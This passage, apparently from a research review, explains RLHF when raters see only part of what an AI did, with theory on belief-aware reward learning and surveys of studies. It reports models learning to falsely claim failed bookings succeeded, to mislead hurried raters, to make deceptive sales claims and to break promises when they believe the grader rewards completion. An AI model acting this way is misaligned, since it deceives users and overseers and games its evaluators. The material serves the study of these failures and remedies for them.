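Random errors in what the evaluator sees can be easier to correct than missing information. In another example, the evaluator correctly identifies which of two actions the AI took only two thirds of the time. The actions are worth −1 and 2, so the evaluator's expected values are 0 and 1. A learner that has B can undo the averaging and recover the true gap of 3. Lang and colleagues prove that this works even without a record of what the evaluator saw each time, as long as the learner has the probability of each error.

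### Simulations and small errors in B

Lang and colleagues compared naive and belief-aware RLHF in four simulated settings, all with r = 1. They fitted rewards to a simulated evaluator's choices as in their threshold tests, using all 28 pairs of distinct sequences. The belief-aware version, however, used B to predict the choice rates. In each setting, each method produced the same policy in all ten of its runs.

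| Example and success chance | Evaluator's belief | Naive RLHF selects | Belief-aware RLHF selects | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 0.5 | Hidden failure: 0.5 | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 0.1 | Hidden failure: 0.9 | Log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 0.5 | Silent success: 0.9 | Stop | Default install | Default install |
| NumPy, 0.5 | Silent success: 0.1 | Verbose install | Default install | Default install |

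Belief-aware RLHF found the best option in three of the four settings, while naive RLHF found it in none. But both CUDA settings have return ambiguity, so the theory doesn't guarantee success there, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second to luck. Only the two NumPy results follow from the theorem. All four runs also used exact choice rates and the exact B, which no real project would have.

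Finding the right policy doesn't correct the evaluator's beliefs. In the second CUDA setting, stopping is worth 1 but still looks like −4.4 to the evaluator, so they might well be unhappy with an agent even when it does what they want.

For environments without ambiguity, Lang and colleagues also prove that small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred returns. If the assumed matrix is within a small enough distance ρ of the true one, then

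‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · XY(12XY² + 1).

Here ‖G‖ is the length of G as a vector, and Y measures how strongly B can amplify a return function in im Γ. X is large when some change to the returns barely affects what the evaluator expects, which makes the environment nearly ambiguous. The bound also limits the error in J for every policy, so the selected policy falls short of the best by at most twice the bound.

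The NumPy example shows why the designer's assumption about the evaluator's beliefs needs to be accurate. Suppose the evaluator gives a silent success a probability of 10%, but the designer assumes 20%. The learner then divides 0.5 (10% of 5) by 0.2 and values a silent success at 2.5 instead of 5. A success with verbose logging is visibly worth 4, so the agent uses the verbose setting, which is the same overjustification that naive RLHF produces. An assumed probability of just over 12.5% is enough to cause this. But if the true probability is 90%, the agent makes the right choice whatever probability the designer assumes, because 4.5 divided by any probability is more than 4.

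### No safe way to break ties

When ambiguity remains, the learner must choose among return functions that fit equally well, and it can choose a wrong one where naive RLHF would have learned the right one. Lang and colleagues show this with three actions. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a and b look alike to the evaluator and are each worth 1, while c looks different and is worth 2. Naive RLHF learns these values correctly and picks c. If the evaluator thinks a and b are equally likely, a belief-aware learner can fit the same choices by valuing a at 6 and b at −4, and would pick a.

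Giving look-alikes equal values would fix this example, but it isn't safe in general. In the CUDA example with a suspicion of 0.5, the rule would assign −2 to both stopping and a hidden failure, the same values that lead naive RLHF to hide errors. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for algorithms that act conservatively when several return functions fit, but they don't propose one.

### Beliefs about features

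Designers are unlikely to know the belief matrix B. It can differ from one evaluator to the next, and it needs a column for every possible sequence of states. With 100 states and sequences of length ten, there could be 10²⁰ columns, and people don't hold that many separate probabilities in their heads.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, the higher-level properties that people care about. Each sequence s has a true strength λ(s, f) for each feature f. An evaluator who sees o believes the strength to be ε(o, f). If R(f) is the reward for feature f, the true return and the evaluator's rating are

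G(s) = Σ λ(s, f) R(f) and rating(o) = Σ ε(o, f) R(f), summed over all features f.

To keep the theory simple, Lang and Forré mostly assume that evaluators give these ratings directly instead of comparing pairs. The designer knows λ and ε and uses the ratings to infer R. Ambiguity remains if some change to R leaves all ratings the same but alters the return of a possible sequence. If no such change exists, the belief model is *complete*, and the ratings determine G. The model is complete whenever the true features of every possible sequence are a weighted sum of the feature strengths that the evaluator believes are present on various occasions. The ratings can therefore determine G even if the evaluator is wrong about particular cases, provided that their beliefs vary enough overall.

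In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator rates four pieces of code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece has a vulnerability, but the evaluator misses it and believes that none of the four is vulnerable. The ratings determine the rewards for the other three features but don't constrain the reward for vulnerabilities at all, so a return function compatible with the feedback could favour vulnerable code.

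A fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices, removes the ambiguity. Suppose the evaluator rates valid code with no other features at 2 and valid code with a vulnerability they notice at −3, so a vulnerability is worth −5. The learner can then lower the value of the code whose vulnerability the evaluator missed from 2 to −3. To do this, it must detect the vulnerability on its own and correctly model the evaluator as having missed it. If it had only the original four pieces and modelled the evaluator as having noticed the vulnerability, it would infer that vulnerabilities don't matter to the evaluator.

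### Models that cover the evaluator's

Designers also don't know exactly which features evaluators think in. Lang and Forré show that designers can use a substitute model if it *covers* the true one, meaning that for every reward the true model allows, the substitute allows some reward that gives the same returns and the same ratings. If the substitute is also complete, any of its rewards that fits the ratings gives the correct return function. However, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. A richer set of features is more likely to cover the evaluator's own, but may need more varied feedback to make the model complete.

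One example involves a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The return counts how often the hand presses while it is over the button. The evaluator watches from below, so they can't tell whether the hand is in the upper or the lower row. If the reward for each position is unrestricted, the learner can add 1 for pressing in one position and subtract 1 for pressing in its mirror image without changing any rating. But the evaluator presumably doesn't care whether the grid is rotated or reflected. If the designer allows only rewards that stay the same under those changes and that reward nothing but presses, the ambiguity disappears. This restricted model still covers the evaluator's, even though it describes individual positions and the evaluator thinks only about how the hand and button relate.

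For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose taking features from the internal activity of a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. One version of the network would take the full record of what the AI did as input and produce λ. Another would take what the evaluator saw and produce ε. The designer would train a linear layer on the second version to predict the ratings, then attach that layer to the first version to score the AI's behaviour. The designer would not need to list the evaluator's features, as long as some linear map from the network's features to the evaluator's exists. In support, they cite work on sparse autoencoders, which extract human-interpretable features from a network's activity.

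It is hard to get the second version to share the evaluator's mistakes. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable stage of its training. But a network can imitate someone's answers while its internal activity still tracks what is true. When the evaluator's only problem is missing information, they suggest showing the same network what the evaluator saw. The method then differs from ordinary RLHF only in that the reward model doesn't read the full record while it learns from the ratings. But a network and a person who lack the same information may fill the gap differently. In the CUDA example, the network's features might fit a 10% chance of a hidden failure when the evaluator suspects a 50% chance.

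Comparisons would add a further difficulty, because they determine the ratings only up to a constant. The constant is harmless if the feature strengths add up to the same total for every input, but in a network's internal activity they usually don't. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and did not test it. It would also require evaluators to recognise each kind of flaw at least some of the time. For example, if they never noticed any vulnerabilities, their ratings would contain no information about how much they mind them.

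## What this means for the reward models of language models

When a language model answers a question with the help of a search engine, the state includes its queries, the pages it retrieved, any files it changed and the answer. The observation is what the evaluator reads, which is often just the answer. Lang and colleagues point to ChatGPT users, who rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down but don't see the web pages behind them. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on this feedback.

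A language model also writes much of what the rater reads. Lang and colleagues leave this out by assuming that observations depend only on the state and not directly on the AI's actions. A simple way to include it is to count each message as part of the state once the model has sent it. The rater's belief then depends on how much they trust the message.

Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight and the booking fails. The return is 0 for reporting the error and −1 for falsely claiming success, and it would have been 1 for a real booking. A rater who reads that the flight is booked, and thinks this is true with probability q, expects a return of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. The rater therefore values the false claim above the honest report whenever q is above 50%, and values it at 0.9 when q is 95%.

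Letting the reward model read the tool calls doesn't fix this if the rater still can't see them. The rater's choices are the same whether or not the booking went through, so with enough data the reward model would learn to ignore the failed call.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model until its own probabilities account for the raters' choices. It relies on the earlier formula for the best policy under a penalty for drifting. Solving that formula for the return gives

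G(A) = λ ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) + c,

where λ is the weight of the penalty, π₀(A) is the original model's probability of answer A, π(A) is the trained model's, and c is a constant for the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model in place of the return, and the constant cancels. But the choices come from raters who saw only the observations, so the return that DPO fits is G_obs. With unlimited data, it produces the same policy as naive RLHF with the same penalty.

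A fairly modest majority among raters can produce a model that almost always lies about failures. In the booking example with β = 1, raters prefer the false claim to the honest report 71% of the time. Suppose the original model makes the false claim after 1% of failed bookings and otherwise reports the error. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the false claim by e⁹, or about 8,100, so the model then makes it after 99% of failed bookings.

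### Missing information, too little time and too little skill

Raters can also be wrong about things they can see. Lang and Forré distinguish a rater who can't see what the AI did from one who can't judge it, such as someone who can read a mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct. Lack of time also causes mistakes. A rater with three minutes to check a long document may miss an error they would have found in an hour.

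The 2024 model describes only the problem of missing information. The reasoning behind its main theorem works for any difference between G_obs and G, so hurried or unskilled raters can also cause deceptive inflation and overjustification. However, the remedies differ. Showing the tool calls helps a rater who couldn't see them before, but it gives a hurried rater more to read, and an unskilled rater may not understand them.

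An experimenter could isolate the effect of missing information by training two copies of a model, each on feedback from a different group of raters. Both groups would be equally skilled and have plenty of time, but only one would see the full record of what the model did. Most of the experiments on language models don't do this.

### Wrong answers that hurried raters accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an early study with human raters, compared people's judgements of a model's outputs before and after RLHF. For question answering, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was right. They could read the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the model's argument for its answer. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own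 tests.

RLHF barely improved correctness, but it raised the raters' approval and their false-positive rate (the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct).

| Task and training reward | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
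| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

If a correct output is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and approval counts as an estimate of 1, then each false positive overestimates the output's value by 1. The average overestimation error is then the false-positive rate times the share of outputs that are wrong. In the setting with the general reward model, about half the answers were wrong, so the error rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.35 after RLHF. Approval, which corresponds to J_obs, also rose, so the trained model meets the definition of deceptive inflation relative to the model before RLHF.

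The raters had the passage in front of them, so their main limitation was time. They also didn't supply the training reward. For programming, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. The programs were also harder to read, which left the students more dependent on their tests.

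Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs made that paper's training unrealistic and prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. In the question-answering task, the reward model never saw the passage. The model in training saw only a shortened version, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. As a result, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers sound correct.

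Chandna and colleagues then retrained with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but the reward hacking did not return, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They didn't rerun the human study or retrain in the other two settings. Wen and colleagues told them that limiting the reward model's information was deliberate, because real evaluators also work with limited information.

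A reward model that scores an argument without seeing the passage has a partial view, so this training involved missing information even though the human study didn't. But the 2024 model assumes that the AI sees the whole state, and the AI here usually lacked the relevant text too. The human results still show that people can become worse at spotting a model's errors after RLHF, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens when the training works as intended.

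### Failed bookings that users can't see

The booking example resembles an experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by another copy of the same model. In one environment, the assistant tries to book something for the user, but the booking tool returns an error. The user doesn't see the tool call and tends to give negative feedback if the assistant mentions the error.

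The assistant learned to say falsely that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to act as if it had never tried to book, or to cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from them.

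This environment has the information gap that the 2024 model describes, and training produced the predicted failure. But the main comparison is between the assistant before and after training, and the tool calls were hidden from users in both cases. Users who could see the failed call might still have punished the assistant for reporting bad news. The experiment therefore demonstrates deceptive inflation under partial observability without showing how much of it the missing information caused.

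The other three environments involve different weaknesses. In one, users who want to do something harmful reward the assistant for encouraging them, and they can see what it wrote. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the assistant learned to recognise them and encouraged only them. By contrast, missing information affects all users equally, as Williams and colleagues point out, so an assistant can exploit it without singling out particular users.

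### What listeners believe, and what models believe about graders

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures deception by its effect on a listener's beliefs. In one task, a language model plays a seller who knows the features of a house, and another plays a buyer who doesn't. The measure, *belief misalignment*, is the distance between the buyer's beliefs and the truth after the conversation, minus the distance before it, divided by the number of things the seller said. If the house has no garage, and the buyer goes from 50% to 90% sure that it has one, the distance for that feature rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

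Unlike overestimation error, this measure counts a buyer's mistaken doubt that a house has a garage as heavily as a mistaken belief that it has one. It also weights every feature equally, whatever the buyer would pay for it. Even so, it tracked people's judgements of deceptiveness better than four other measures, with a correlation of 0.79 across 60 dialogues.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the larger Llama 3.1 model's score in the house task rose from 0.20 to 0.67 after instruction tuning, the further training that includes RLHF. In a task where the model gives nutrition advice, its score fell from 0.52 to 0.33. The house-task result fits the theory but doesn't test it. The buyer's missing information matches the 2024 model, but no such buyer supplied the feedback that trained the seller, and instruction tuning also changes many other things.

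In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

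A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had read that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had read that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The result bears on whether an agent that hides errors does so out of habit or because it adapts to what it believes its grader rewards. An agent that adapts may hide errors only when it believes nobody is checking. The experiment isn't a test of partial observability either, because nobody's view of the work was restricted.

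### Padded answers

There is much less evidence for overjustification. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites several studies in which reward models and automatic evaluators that imitate human judgement favour longer responses. Wen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a model trained on votes from the website Stack Exchange wrote long answers of lower quality.

Padding could be overjustification. Suppose a short answer is worth 10, but a rater who can't check it values it at 6. A page of supporting detail might raise the rater's estimate to 8 while lowering the answer's true value to 9, because it takes longer to read. The underestimation error then falls from 4 to 1, and the true return falls by 1. But raters may also prefer a long answer because the detail hides a mistake, which would be deceptive inflation, or because they like long answers. To tell these explanations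 apart, an experiment would have to measure how far raters undervalue the short answer and how much the extra text lowers its true value. None of the experiments described here does that, so none isolates overjustification in language models.

### Showing raters what happened

The most direct remedy is to collect feedback after the missing facts come out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that recommend products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot saw a table of each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Under ordinary RLHF, a simulated customer rated the conversation as soon as it ended. Under the new method, the customer first saw the simulated outcome of their decision, such as whether the product they bought met their needs.

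The two methods differ mainly in what the evaluator knows when giving feedback, so this study comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of missing information, although a language model played the evaluator during training. With immediate feedback, the customers' satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their decisions fell. For example, the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

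Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. True utility was −1 for a purchase that failed the buyer's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase at the lowest price.

| Result in the human study | Immediate feedback | Feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
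| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so the chatbots had nearly the same J_obs even though their values of J were far apart. Liang and colleagues had trained both with DPO, which uses no separate reward model, so the study also shows the problem arising in practice without one.

The simulated outcome can be somewhat inaccurate as long as it doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, because then raising the customer's hopes can't improve it. But the simulation can't show consequences that it leaves out. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. If training works the same way, it won't correct a chatbot that talks customers out of a good purchase.

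Abdulhai and colleagues instead penalised false beliefs directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to lower belief misalignment in the house task, and it scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned model. Its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 against 0.53, though both figures varied a lot between conversations. The method requires the true features of the house and a running estimate of the buyer's beliefs. Both are easy to get in a simulation, but a developer who had the true facts in a real task could show them to the raters.

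Giving every rater full information is expensive, so developers might add a few fully informed labels to many cheap ones. Pooling the two kinds doesn't work well. In the booking example, uninformed raters prefer the false claim 71% of the time and informed raters 27% of the time, so informed raters would have to supply about 48% of the labels before most labels favored the honest report. Informed labels are more useful if the learner knows which ones they are. In the CUDA example, an informed rater could judge whether a hidden failure is worse than stopping, which feedback based on the logs alone may not settle.

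Another option is to detect deception inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input. A similar probe had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but theirs did little better than chance on their RLHF-trained model. One possible reason is that the model's internal activity contained no sign that its outputs were wrong. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, report less deception from small agents that they trained alongside a monitor. The monitor reads the full record and points out deception to the grader.

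These remedies change what raters or monitors see, or penalise false beliefs, but none estimates a rater's belief matrix and corrects for it. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) comes closer in a card-sorting task where a person teaches a rule to an artificial learner. The learner looks for signs that the teacher is wrong about what it has learned, then tells the teacher what it has understood. For language models, a developer could start by asking raters what they think happened behind an answer and comparing their guesses with the record. In the booking example, raters would guess whether the booking went through, and the comparison would give a direct estimate of q.
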